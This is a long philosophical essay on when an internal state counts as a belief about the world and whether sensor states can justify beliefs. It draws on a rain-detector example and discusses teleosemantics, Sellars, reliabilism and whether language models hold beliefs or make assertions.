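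## When is an internal state a belief about the world?

Before asking whether the detector could represent facts about water or dew, we have to ask whether any of its states is about anything. Inside the device, 0.659 is only a setting, although we have been reading it as a forecast of rain. Philosophers call what a state is about its *content*, and much of their work on content starts from the possibility of error, because a state about rain must be able to be wrong about rain.

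A forecast of 0.659 is hard to call simply right or wrong, so suppose the engineer adds an internal flag that goes up whenever the detector's number exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the sensor fires. While the flag is up, a motor keeps a skylight closed. If the flag means that it is raining, it would have been wrong in 140 of the 410 logged hours when the sensor fired. A theory of content has to explain why the flag would have been wrong about rain in those 140 hours rather than right about something else.

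### Why correlation is not enough

On one view, a state is about whatever it correlates with. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of smoke from the windows of a house, which carries information about a fire inside in the weak sense that it raises the probability of one. The flag likewise carries information about rain, but also about many other things. Suppose that dew caused all 140 of the dry firings. When the flag is up, the probability of rain is 0.659, but the probability of *rain or dew* is 1. If the flag is about whatever it correlates with most strongly, it is about rain or dew, and it was right all 410 times. This is known as the disjunction problem. Shea points out that immediate causes make the problem worse, because a state usually correlates more strongly with them than with distant causes. The flag's immediate cause is a current in a wire.

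Fred Dretske's 1981 theory uses a stricter notion of information. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that, on this theory, a state carries the information that it is raining only if the probability of rain is 1, given the state and certain background conditions. A state can't carry this information in dry weather, so to explain how a state can be false, Dretske ties its content to a learning period. The state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of that period, and it is false if it later occurs without that condition. By this test the flag was never about rain, because rain accompanied only two-thirds of the firings in training. It may be about water on the contacts. If so, and a loose wire later raised the flag on a dry roof, the flag would be wrong about water, not rain. The theory also requires learning to end at some point, which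 never happens if an engineer retrains the detector every month.

### What a state is for

Many theories therefore add *function*, meaning what a state is for. A thing can fail to perform its function and still have it. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. Millière and Buckner apply the idea to a frog with a neural state that flies usually cause and bees occasionally do. If correlation alone determined the state's content, that content would be "fly or bee". But if natural selection favoured the state for its role in catching flies, its function is to detect flies, and it is wrong when a bee sets it off.

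Ruth Millikan looks for the function in whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. Shea illustrates her theory with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances for the others, and two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. The other bees, the consumers, fly to that spot. Doing so helped their ancestors survive when there was nectar there, so the dance means that there is nectar there and is false if there is none, whether or not most dances are accurate. In the detector, the consumer is the skylight motor. Suppose the engineer has kept the motor because it keeps rain off her floor, and closing the skylight against dew doesn't benefit her. The flag then means that it is raining, and it is wrong during the 140 dewy hours, even though "rain or dew" fits its behaviour better.

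Karen Neander starts from causes instead. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with these states caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Neander takes the states to represent small, dark, moving objects. By analogy, the flag would be about water on the contacts, since that is what the sensor responds to. Dew would then cause no error, though a loose wire would. So two functional theories can assign different contents to the same device with the same history. The PhilPapers summary in *teleological accounts of mental content* gives this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to functional theories.

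Shea's own theory uses both correlation and function. Roughly, a state is about the condition whose correlation with it explains how the system performs its function. The flag helps keep the floor dry because it correlates with rain, so it is about rain. Shea's theory does not rely on consumers because they are hard to find in a brain, where connections run forwards, backwards and sideways. They may be just as hard to find in a transformer, since each layer uses the output of earlier layers and supplies later ones.

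### How training supplies a function

The detector's numbers did not evolve, so any function they have must come from something other than evolution. In later work, Dretske described how learning could provide a function. An animal sees a light, reaches to the right and gets a peanut, and eventually it reaches right whenever the light comes on. The habit formed because the light indicated a peanut on the right. For Dretske, the animal's new internal state therefore means that there is a peanut on the right, and it acquires this meaning within the animal's lifetime.

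Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training does something similar for language models. Weight settings that reduce the loss tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do in evolution. Mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights toward lower loss, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters for function. Training produced the detector's 0.659 because 0.5 or 0.9 would have given a higher loss on the log.

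However, the loss compares the detector's forecasts with what the engineer wrote down, so it is unclear whether the detector's function is to match her entries or the weather. This hardly matters with the original log, since she wrote "rain" when it rained. But in the altered log, the "rain" column recorded a neighbour's sprinkler. Training on that log favours a state that tracks the sprinkler, though the engineer meant to build a rain detector. Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions may also give some artificial systems their functions. The flag's content would then depend on whether we went by training or by intention, and we would need a reason to prefer one of them.

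Functions of this kind also depend on history. If lightning fused some scrap metal into an exact copy of the trained detector, the copy would respond to rain just as the original does, but none of its states would have a function, and so none would have content. Shea discusses the human version of this case, "swampman". We use representations to explain why a creature succeeds or fails in its surroundings, and when swampman first appears, it is unclear whether anything he does should count as success. Once he starts to learn from feedback, his own short history can give his states functions. We can explain step by step how the detector's firing leads to 0.659 without mentioning content, but we need content to explain why the skylight tends to be closed when it rains.

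Researchers can test some of these conditions on real models. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a network's internal activity, identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a change to a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. Its states therefore carried information about the board, and the model used that information. These results don't establish that the states can be *wrong*. On a functional theory, that depends on what training selected them for.

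Millière and Buckner describe a further test for when we have a theory of what a state is supposed to track. Suppose a sentence has a singular subject and a model continues it with a plural verb. If a probe shows that the model's internal state encodes "plural", and changing only that state to "singular" corrects the verb, this is some evidence that the model misrepresented the subject.

### From text to the world

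A language model has no moisture sensor and may have learned only from text. In 1990, Stevan Harnad raised a worry about such systems, using the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The dictionary defines every word using only other Chinese words, so it is hard to see how any of them could come to mean anything to the learner. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same worry for neural networks, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. "Grounding" here means connecting a representation to what it is about. This differs from the relation between picketing and a strike, though a theory of content is also an account of which facts ground content in that other sense.

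Coelho Mollo and Millière think that adding a camera to a language model doesn't solve the problem. Linking the word "rain" to an image of rain links one representation to another, and we would still have to explain what makes the image about rain. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict how these recordings continue. In their view, this network would differ from a language model only in degree. It would receive far more detail about the world, but it would still learn only from records produced by people's contact with the world.

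Text carries information about the world through the people who write it. If the engineer writes "pouring again, shut the skylight" because it is pouring, her diary correlates with the weather, and a model trained on many such diaries can learn this correlation. The connection is indirect, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that causal theories of content have to allow for indirect connections anyway. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

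Coelho Mollo and Millière require an internal state to have the function of tracking something in the world, as well as correlating with it. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin's doubt that predicting the next token could give a model's states the function of tracking anything outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that developers usually train models further, on people's ratings of their outputs. If raters prefer factually accurate answers, this training selects internal states partly for their contribution to accuracy. They conclude that a text-only model can have states about the world, and that a model with a camera might not. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they also allow that some models can have such states in limited domains without training on human ratings.

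### Does the model aim at truth or at text?

A state can be about rain without being a belief that it is raining, as when someone imagines rain. Hofweber and colleagues therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that language models have states about the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Their argument relies on their view that truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for imagining.

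Pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, adjusts the weights until the model's probabilities match that text. The model's states are supposed to help with this prediction, and a state that hinders it is defective. Truth matters only so far as it helps to predict text. Suppose most diarists in the training data write "rain" whenever the roof is wet. A model that represents every wet roof as rained on may predict their diaries very well. Its representation of the weather is often false, but on this view it is not defective. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training has no beliefs, even if it has built an internal model of the world to predict text.

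The same reasoning affects which norms apply to the model. Hofweber and colleagues say that people should avoid contradictory beliefs because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. Internet text is full of contradictions, so a model that is only supposed to reproduce that text has no reason to avoid them.

Further training can change what the states are supposed to do. If human raters reward truthful answers, states survive this training partly because they help make answers truthful, so truth can become part of the standard for judging them. Hofweber and colleagues suggest two other ways to make truth part of that standard. Developers can connect a model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it, or they can select the original training text for its truth. Training on text that merely happens to be true isn't enough, because it doesn't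 give the states the function of being true.

Hofweber and colleagues have doubts about some of these proposals. Raters reward what they *believe* to be true, so if a rater thinks that every wet roof means rain, her feedback will favour the same mistake that the diaries did. A camera may also connect a model only to how things look. They leave open exactly what makes truth the standard for a state, and conclude only that models that are tuned, connected to sensors, or trained on text selected for truth might well have beliefs.

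The doubt about raters seems too strong if it is meant to rule out truth as a standard, since a child also learns from teachers who can reward only what they take to be true. On a functional theory, what matters is why the raters approve. If they generally approve of answers about rain because they have looked outside, truth is part of the explanation, even if they sometimes make mistakes. If they approve of confident errors just as readily, the training selects for confidence.

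The claim about pre-training faces another difficulty. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a similar objection, that language models can't represent the world because developers train them only to predict words. They reply that the objection would also threaten human cognition. Natural selection favoured reproduction, so if a process's final goal set the standard for every state it produced, truth wouldn't be the standard for human beliefs either. They add that a model could represent the world in order to predict the next word. Hofweber and colleagues accept this, but think that prediction is the only standard for such representations.

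Millikan's theory suggests that some states of a pre-trained model could have truth as a standard while others do not. As Shea explains, the bees' behaviour in response to a dance has a series of functions, which include flying to a certain place, getting nectar and helping the hive survive. The dance means that there is nectar at that place, rather than that the hive will survive, because the nectar's location is the more specific condition that explains how this behaviour worked. Similarly, a state in a pre-trained model might have lowered the loss because it tracked rain. It would then fail at its specific function when it misrepresented the weather, even if the model predicted the next word correctly. This argument doesn't apply where an inaccurate picture predicts the text better, as with diarists who report rain whenever they see a wet roof.

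Having truth as a standard might still not be enough for belief. Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like state: it should track the truth, be consistent with the system's other states, be readable in the same way across topics, and guide what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein also found that probes trained to recognise true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had apparently learned some superficial feature that correlated with truth. This failure of the methods for finding beliefs doesn't show that the models had none.

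### Is "supposed to be true" a normative claim?

If these functional theories are right, the flag is supposed to go up only when it is raining. "Supposed to" can have a purely biological sense here, which doesn't imply that anything ought to happen. A tapeworm's hooks are supposed to hold on to its host's gut, in the sense that holding on explains why tapeworms have hooks, but nobody has a reason to help them do it. Neander calls this kind of standard "descriptive normativity", a term that Coelho Mollo and Millière adopt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* likewise reports that proponents of functional theories treat these "norms" as descriptive, not prescriptive. They do so partly because of Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is".

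The word "correct" is ambiguous in the same way. A correct belief may be one that is merely true, or one that is as a belief ought to be. Hofweber and colleagues' argument works if "correct" means only "true". It requires a standard that belief has and imagination lacks, and a state's training history could provide one.

*Normativists* about belief hold that the second reading is essential to what a belief is. Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, contrasts having a certain temperature, which depends on physical facts alone, with being offside in football, which depends partly on the rules of the game. For normativists, belief is like being offside. They commonly argue that a belief is correct only if it is true, that correctness is normative, and that nothing could be a belief without being subject to this standard.

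Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reject the middle step in *Against Content Normativity* (2009). They argue that sorting beliefs into true and false doesn't by itself imply that anyone ought to have the true ones, just as sorting animals into mammals and non-mammals doesn't imply anything about which animals there ought to be. They also argue that a norm of truth couldn't guide anyone. To follow a norm of believing that it is raining only if it is, a person would first have to form a view about whether it is raining, and that view would already be the belief the norm was supposed to guide. A normativist can reply that a standard may apply to people who cannot consult it, but the standard then needs a basis other than its role in their thinking.

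David Papineau, who himself defends a functional theory of content, goes further in *There Are No Norms of Belief* (2013). He argues that belief carries no special "ought" of its own. People usually have practical, moral or personal reasons to want true beliefs, but a false belief about something trivial need not violate any requirement. On his view, if the flag is false on a dewy morning, this is wrong only relative to what the engineer wants from her skylight.

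Schnurr also rejects normativism, but because she wants a *strong* norm of belief, one that imposes real obligations and that nobody can opt out of. She thinks a norm built into the nature of the mind would be the wrong kind, because it would rule out some acceptable beliefs and permit some unacceptable ones. She extends her criticism to definitions of belief in terms of function. One problem she raises for these theories is how to classify mental states that deviate badly from epistemic standards. This would count against Hofweber and colleagues too, since they use a standard to distinguish beliefs from other states. A critic of normativism therefore can't assume that defining belief by its function, instead of by what one ought to believe, solves the problem.

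If the functional reading is correct, the detector's flag can be about rain, and wrong about it, without depending on any fact about what ought to be believed. But just as the tapeworm has no reason to hold on, there may be no reason for anyone to revise a state that fails at its function.

### Which rule is the system following?

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument, inspired by Wittgenstein, that threatens to bring norms back into content. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both operations, so they can't settle which one she meant.

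Kripke argues that her disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle what she means by "plus". Her dispositions are finite, since she would die before finishing a sufficiently long sum, and they include dispositions to make mistakes. If "plus" meant whatever she was disposed to answer, she could never be wrong about it. He also objects that a disposition concerns what she will say, while the meaning of "plus" determines what she should say.

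The "rainish" hours create the same problem for the detector. Every rainy hour in the log was also rainish, so the training is compatible with the flag meaning either "rain" or "rainish". If the flag goes up on a rainy day after the log ends, it is right if it means "rain" and wrong if it means "rainish". The earlier puzzle was about which pattern a learner should expect to continue, while this one is about which hypothesis the flag expresses. If only a fact about how the detector *ought* to go on could settle this, the flag going up would still make rain more probable, but the detector couldn't have a belief about rain without a normative fact.

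Millikan replies to Kripke by appealing to functions. When we explain why closing the skylight kept the floor dry, we mention water falling through the opening. We don't mention the date the log ended, because it had no effect on the floor. The explanation therefore selects "rain" over "rainish", although both fit the log. Critics can ask why the better explanation should involve "rain", and the answer seems to require that some properties are more suitable for explanation than others, independent of our interests. David Lewis held that some properties are more *natural* in this sense. That is a substantial metaphysical assumption, but not an obviously normative one.

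Glüer and Wikforss would also question the move from meaning to "should". If she means addition, then 125 is the true answer, but whether she ought to give it depends on other things, such as whether she is trying to mislead someone. It also seems natural to say that she ought to answer 125 *because* she means addition. If so, what she means explains the "ought", and the "ought" can't be what makes her mean addition. To avoid this, a normativist would need a basic norm that applies to her before it is settled what she means.

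In Kripke's own solution, we say that someone means addition when her answers agree closely enough with the community's, and we correct her when they don't. People train language models in a similar way, with texts and ratings from a community of speakers. If content depends on what a community in fact accepts and corrects, a sociologist could describe its basis without endorsing any norms. But if the community can be mistaken about the correct use of its words, its practice doesn't determine what they mean, and the skeptic can raise the same doubt about the whole community.

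### Content as the most reasonable interpretation

Donald Davidson approaches content by asking how we could interpret someone from scratch. On his view, called *radical interpretation*, we look for a set of beliefs and preferences that would make sense of her choices. Shea explains that if these choices satisfy some minimal conditions of rationality, we can model her as having ranked preferences and degrees of belief about what her actions would bring about. For Davidson, being open to such interpretation is a key part of having beliefs. He also thinks no account of content can avoid normative terms.

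In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), J. Robert G. Williams develops this into a theory of what *gives* a belief its content. On his theory, the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that makes her most reasonable, given her experience and what she is disposed to do. Being reasonable includes being consistent, believing what one's evidence supports, and wanting things that it makes sense to want.

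On one interpretation, the detector believes that it is raining when its sensor fires, and it closes the skylight because it wants a dry floor. On another, it believes that closing skylights pleases the moon, and it wants to please the moon whenever its contacts are wet. Both interpretations fit everything the detector does, and both could be consistent. The first makes the detector more reasonable, because a firing moisture sensor supports the belief that it is raining and a dry floor is worth wanting. If this is why the first interpretation is correct, then facts about what it is reasonable to believe partly ground the fact that the flag is about rain.

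That would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to ground a learned system's reasons in non-normative evidence alone. The sensor's firing would still raise the probability of rain, and training would still explain the number 0.659. But describing that number as a degree of belief *that it is raining* would rely on a normative fact. A norm that the detector cannot represent would help determine what it believes, even before we asked whether that belief was justified.

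One reply is to replace reasonableness with something non-normative. This would have to be more than consistency and Bayes's theorem, since a system with the rainish prior satisfies both. Daniel Dennett appeals to prediction. In Shea's example, someone who has arranged to meet a colleague in a Canberra café in three months can predict where the colleague will be at that time. Nobody could predict this by tracking the physical events in the colleague's body. For Dennett, such successes reveal real patterns in behaviour, and to have beliefs is to show these patterns. Shea counts this as a naturalistic theory, unlike Davidson's. But very different sets of beliefs and desires may yield the same predictions, as they do for the detector. Alternatively, we could keep reasonableness and explain it by non-normative facts, such as how reliably a way of forming beliefs leads to truth in a range of circumstances.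 The dispute about content would then depend on the earlier dispute about what makes a prior right.

It is also unclear how well radical interpretation suits present language models. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals, and they find the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more confident. Millière and Buckner report them as arguing that we are justified in saying that models answer questions, and that answering a question involves having beliefs and intentions. But an interpreter who insists on seeing a model as reasonable may explain away real failures. If a model gives opposite answers to a question and its paraphrase, we could credit it with a subtle view on which the two questions differ, or conclude that it has no settled belief.

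Functional theories and radical interpretation may be right about different states. Shea restricts his theory to representations simpler than beliefs and desires. His book opens with Martin Davies's remark that correlation and function might account for the content of states below the level of belief but are unlikely to work for beliefs themselves. Williams uses functions to explain the contents of perception and intention, and then uses those contents to interpret beliefs and desires. A robot's camera state could then be about a chair because of its function. The robot's belief that the corridor is blocked would have its content partly because that is a reasonable thing to believe on seeing a chair there. On this view, normative facts are first needed at the step from the camera state to the belief.

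## Can a sensor state justify a belief?

Even if the robot's camera state is about a chair, it may not justify the robot's belief that the corridor is blocked. We ordinarily assume that seeing something is a good reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) starts with someone who sees a ripe lemon in a supermarket and, it seems, quite reasonably believes that a lemon is there. But the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that what the senses provide can't by itself justify anything.

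### Sellars's dilemma

Empiricists traditionally held that our knowledge of the world has a foundation of particular facts, which we learn directly from the senses without having to know anything else. Sellars (1956), in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, attacked this idea as a form of what he called the "Myth of the Given". Philosophers usually condense his argument into a dilemma, which for sensors runs as follows:

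1. A sensor state either has propositional content, meaning that it represents something as being the case, or it has none.
2. If it has none, it can't support a belief, because support holds only between things that can be true or false.
3. If it has such content, it can support a belief only if it is itself justified.
4. So no sensor state can justify a belief without needing justification itself.

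Sellars argued that many philosophers of his time confused a sensation, which a baby can have, with a piece of knowledge, which can serve as evidence for other claims. They thought that someone who looks at a tomato directly senses a red patch. But a patch is a thing, and what we know are facts, such as the fact that the patch is red. If sensing is only contact with the patch, it isn't knowledge. If it includes knowing that the patch is red, it requires an ability to classify things as red, which most empiricists think people have to learn. Yet the philosophers he criticized also thought that sensing needed no learning.

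In the rain detector, the sensor state is easy to tell apart from what the detector has learned. The contacts on the roof conduct electricity when wet as soon as the engineer installs them, and nobody would describe the current as knowledge. The detector has the number 0.659 only because of training.

Suppose water on the contacts raises a voltage, and the sensor fires when the voltage passes 2 volts. A voltage isn't true or false, so by premise 2 it supports nothing. But it is true *that the voltage is above 2 volts*, and this fact raises the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.659. This suggests replying to Sellars that a state without content can support a hypothesis, because the fact that the state occurs can make the hypothesis more probable. Tree rings, for example, support claims about past droughts in this way without representing anything.

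Sellars could accept this and point out that the rings are evidence for someone who knows about them. If a fact could justify the detector's forecast merely by making rain more probable, the temperature of the detector's casing might justify it too, even though nothing in the device responds to that temperature. We could avoid this by counting only states that help cause the forecast. Jeffrey's rule, from the example of the cloth seen by candlelight, similarly starts from changes that experience causes. But the rule applies equally well to changes caused by a blow to the head, so it can't be what makes a change reasonable.

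Premise 3 is plausible for beliefs, but it isn't obvious that it applies to sensor states. Even if the firing does represent water on the contacts, it would be odd to ask what justifies a voltage, because a sensor reading can be inaccurate without being irrational. Beliefs need justification because a thinker can give them up when she finds reasons against them, while perceptual states often persist despite such reasons. Two lines in a well-known illusion still look unequal after we have measured them, and nobody is at fault for seeing them that way.

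However, a state can have content and need no justification, yet still not justify a belief. Imagining a chair in the corridor has much the same content as seeing one there, but it is no reason to turn back. So anyone who rejects premise 3 has to explain what else enables a sensor state to justify a belief.

### Thermometers and knowers

Sellars considers a simple answer, that someone who says "This is green" expresses knowledge if she tends to say it when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions. He connects this with what the philosopher H. H. Price called the "thermometer view", since a thermometer also responds reliably to its surroundings. Sellars agrees that reliability gives the report a kind of authority, because other people can infer from it that something green is there. But he adds that the speaker must *recognise* this authority. She has to know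 that her saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things, which requires her to know what the standard conditions are. If so, nobody can know any fact by observation without also knowing some general facts.

On Sellars's view, calling a state knowledge places it in the "logical space of reasons", where a speaker has to be able to defend her claims, rather than describing it empirically. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees therefore gives knowledge only to the person who reads it. Similarly, the detector and the engineer can both produce a forecast of 0.659, but only the engineer can defend it, by citing the 410 firings in her log and the 270 rainy hours among them.

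This seems to lead to a regress. To know her reports are reliable, the speaker needs earlier observations, but those would have been knowledge only if she had already known her reports were reliable. Sellars answers that she can now remember the earlier facts and cite them as evidence, even if she didn't know them when they occurred. A child may say "green" correctly for years before any of these utterances expresses knowledge. Training could play the same role for a machine, since no single training step would have to produce knowledge. But the detector keeps none of the log, so it never reaches the stage where it could cite earlier facts as evidence.

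More generally, Sellars thinks it is a radical mistake to suppose that epistemic facts, such as facts about knowledge, can be analysed completely into non-epistemic ones. He compares it to the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics, the supposed error of defining "good" in non-moral terms. If he is right, no description of voltages and frequencies *means* that a forecast is justified. But the forecast's justification could still consist in facts about voltages and frequencies, because grounding is a different relation from analysis. For example, a particular strike may consist in certain drivers' picketing even if nobody can define "strike" in terms of picketing.

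The requirement that a thinker recognise the authority of her own reports is a bigger obstacle, but it is hard to accept. A two-year-old who sees a dog seems to have a justified belief that a dog is there, but she has no view about the reliability of her reports. Sellars could say that her utterances so far only resemble knowledge. Most replies to him start from the conviction that this is wrong.

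### Causes and excuses

Donald Davidson drew an even stricter conclusion in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge*, claiming that nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief. Sensations cause beliefs, but an account of what caused a belief doesn't show that it is justified. For example, a voltage from wet contacts explains the detector's output of 0.659, but an electrical fault could explain the same output on another day.

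This argument works only if causation is the only relation between the voltage and the forecast. Firings are 4.5 times as probable in rain as in dry weather, whereas a fault unrelated to the weather is equally probable in both. So the two voltages differ in how well they support the hypothesis of rain, even though both cause the same output. Davidson would need a separate argument that such support is a reason only when it comes from a belief.

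If he is right, the robot's camera state can cause the belief that a chair is in the way, but only the robot's other beliefs can justify it. These might include the beliefs that it is in an office building and that its camera is working. The detector has nothing else that could pass for a belief, so it lacks even this source of justification.

John McDowell agrees with Davidson that a mere cause can't justify a belief, but he thinks Davidson leaves our beliefs without any rational constraint from the world. In *Mind and World* (1994), he distinguishes a justification from an excuse. If a tornado drops someone in a place she has been banished from, we can't blame her for being there, but she still has no right to be there. A causal impact on the senses can likewise excuse a belief without justifying it. When dew sets off the sensor, we don't blame the detector for its false forecast, but on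 McDowell's view that doesn't justify the forecast.

McDowell avoids the dilemma by rejecting premise 3. He thinks that human experience involves concepts, so a person can see *that a chair is in the way*. In his view, this experience can justify her belief without being a belief that needs justification. This doesn't show that the detector's voltage can justify a belief, because the voltage involves no concepts. Models that process images and sentences in one network are a harder case, because their image states may have the same format as their language states. But a shared format isn't enough for McDowell, who ties concepts to the ability to reflect on one's judgements and revise them.

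### Reliability and entitlement

Alvin Goldman denied that a justified belief requires reasons that the thinker can give. According to his *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that generally produces true beliefs. As *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, this makes justification depend on the causal history of a belief, whether or not the believer understands that history. The paper contrasts this with reflective knowledge, which also requires correct reasoning through explicit arguments. It describes reflective knowledge as necessary to explain how human knowledge accumulates. On Goldman's theory, a two-year-old and a robot could both have justified beliefs, if the robot has beliefs.

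Reliability is non-normative, since it depends only on how often a process gets things right. But we have to decide which process to evaluate. The detector's flag is up in 270 rainy hours and down in 560 dry ones, so it is right in 83% of the logged hours. When it is up, it is right only 66% of the time. A flag that always stayed down would be right 70% of the time. Every belief results from many kinds of process at once, and they differ in reliability, which critics of reliabilism call the generality problem. A reliabilist can answer that the device's actual mechanism determines the relevant process, but that mechanism produces both positions of the flag, and it isn't clear why we should evaluate them together.

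Probabilistic forecasts avoid part of this problem. A forecast of 0.659 is *calibrated* if it rains in 65.9% of the hours with that forecast. However, a detector that ignored its sensor and always forecast 0.30 would also be calibrated on the log. A reliabilist therefore needs a measure that also rewards a forecaster for telling rainy hours from dry ones, as log loss does.

Tyler Burge's *Perceptual Entitlement* (2003) gives a more selective account. It distinguishes justification, which involves reasons, from *entitlement*, a right to rely on a capacity without having or understanding reasons for doing so. Burge argues that perceivers are entitled to their perceptual beliefs because perception is reliable in the kind of environment that gave perceptual states their content. If a scientist secretly moved a person's brain to a vat and fed it false signals, the person's beliefs would mostly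 be false, but she would keep her entitlement. Suppose someone moves the detector from the roof to a steamy bathroom, where the sensor fires constantly. On a simple reliabilist theory, its forecasts would lose their justification there, whereas on an account like Burge's, its reliability on the roof would still be what counts.

Burge wouldn't extend entitlement to the detector, because he doesn't count its firing as perception. Perception involves constancies, such as seeing a wall as white both in sunlight and in shade, and a pair of metal contacts has none. A robot that represents a chair as the same size while driving towards it might qualify. Even then, on Burge's theory, the robot would have a justified belief, in the broad sense, but not a reason for it, since he holds that perceptual states aren't reasons. Someone who wants to show that sensor signals are a learned system's reasons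 can't simply adopt his account.

Crispin Wright uses "entitlement" differently. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) summarizes it as a rational warrant to accept basic propositions that we can't support with evidence without arguing in a circle. The paper's example is that people are generally trustworthy, and it treats social bias in language models as a case of misplaced entitlement. Another natural candidate is that our senses generally work. This would ease Sellars's demand, because a perceiver could accept that her senses are reliable without first proving it. But Wright's warrant doesn't come from evidence, so if a learned system needs it before its sensor signals can justify anything, the signals are at most a partial ground. Patrick Greenough, whose work the paper also uses, adds that such acceptance can amount to knowledge if the accepted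 proposition is true, for instance if people are in fact reliable.

### The clairvoyant

The best-known objection to reliabilism is Laurence BonJour's 1980 case of Norman, who is a reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the claims that clairvoyance is possible and that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true, but as far as he can tell, it has no basis. BonJour thinks that Norman is irrational to hold it, and that reliability therefore can't be enough for justification.

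Declan Smithies gives a similar case in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, a blog post about his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019). A surgeon gives a sleeping patient a brain implant that registers objects behind her head. When she wakes, a doctor holds up some fingers behind her and asks how many. She guesses correctly, to her surprise. Smithies thinks she should suspend judgement, since she has no reason to think one number more likely than another.

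Goldman answers that reliability justifies a belief only if nothing undermines it. He argued that Norman *ought* to reason that if he had such a power, he would surely have found some sign of it by now. Because Norman doesn't reason this way, his belief isn't justified. This handles the case, but it introduces an "ought" into a theory that was supposed to rely on frequencies. Goldman's original 1979 statement of reliabilism suggests a way to avoid this. It requires that the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief if she had also used it. Norman could have reflected on his situation, and he would then have stopped believing. This fact about what he could have done and what would have happened is not obviously normative, although it is hard to say which processes count as available.

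The answer has different consequences for different machines. The detector has no second process that could check its output, so nothing undermines its forecast, and the clairvoyant case gives no reason to call the forecast unjustified. If an engineer secretly wired the detector into a language model, the model would begin to write that it is raining. But it would also have information that it has no access to the weather, and would say so if asked. This model would be in Norman's position, because a process it could have used would have led it to withdraw the claim. On Goldman's theory, then, a more sophisticated system can lack justification where a simple one has it. We draw the same distinction between adults and small children, although critics of reliabilism may find this result absurd.

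### Language models in the space of reasons

Robert Brandom developed Sellars's space of reasons into a theory of assertion. A speaker who asserts something undertakes a *commitment*, which other people can hold her to and which she may or may not be *entitled* to. If she says that the corridor is blocked, she is also committed to saying that a trolley can't get through, and she can't consistently say that the corridor is clear. If someone challenges her, she has to defend the claim, perhaps by mentioning the chair in the way, or withdraw it. On this view, known as *inferentialism*, her words get their meaning from their place in this network of inferences. Brandom relaxes Sellars's demand that a speaker know her observations are reliable. It can be enough that the people who keep track of her commitments regard her as reliable.

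Mirco Sambrotta's *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (2026) applies this theory to language models and defends that article's claim that current models remain outside the space of reasons. He relies on the difference between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits it. Models give reasons and retract statements, but he thinks training has only adjusted them to statistical patterns in text. Human learners, by contrast, enter a practice in which others treat them as answerable for what they say. He therefore calls models' outputs simulations of assertion, or "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody undertakes the commitments.

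A statistical description of a model can't by itself settle whether the model has commitments. Neuroscientists can describe a human speaker's brain without mentioning commitments either, and Millière and Buckner's warning about the redescription fallacy applies here too. Sambrotta's case has to rest on how people treat models and how models respond. In an earlier article, *If God Looked Into AIs* (2023), he argued that a system can be responsible only if its attempts to follow rules can be assessed as right or wrong and it can learn from sanctions. He concluded that today's systems don't qualify, partly because they can't appreciate punishment or reward, though he allowed that future ones might.

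It isn't clear that commitment requires the capacity to suffer. Brandom recognises sanctions that consist only in a change of standing. If the users of a weather model stop believing its forecasts after too many mistakes, the model has lost a kind of entitlement whether or not it can suffer. Developers also correct models in training and users correct them in conversation, and both can change the models' later outputs. Sambrotta considers training with human feedback insufficient because it doesn't make a system responsive to norms *as norms*. He may be right, but then the argument needs to explain what such responsiveness is and how we could detect its absence.

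Other philosophers who start from assertion and inference are more favorable to models. Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026) separates conceptual understanding from conscious awareness, so a system that lacks awareness could still have concepts. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne place chatbots in an intermediate category of "proto-assertion", comparable to the speech of young children. Sambrotta rejects this, arguing that models are not even partially sensitive to inferential norms. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, doesn't defend models but thinks the focus should be on commitment and accountability. A model may refer successfully to things in the world and still make false or unstable claims about them.

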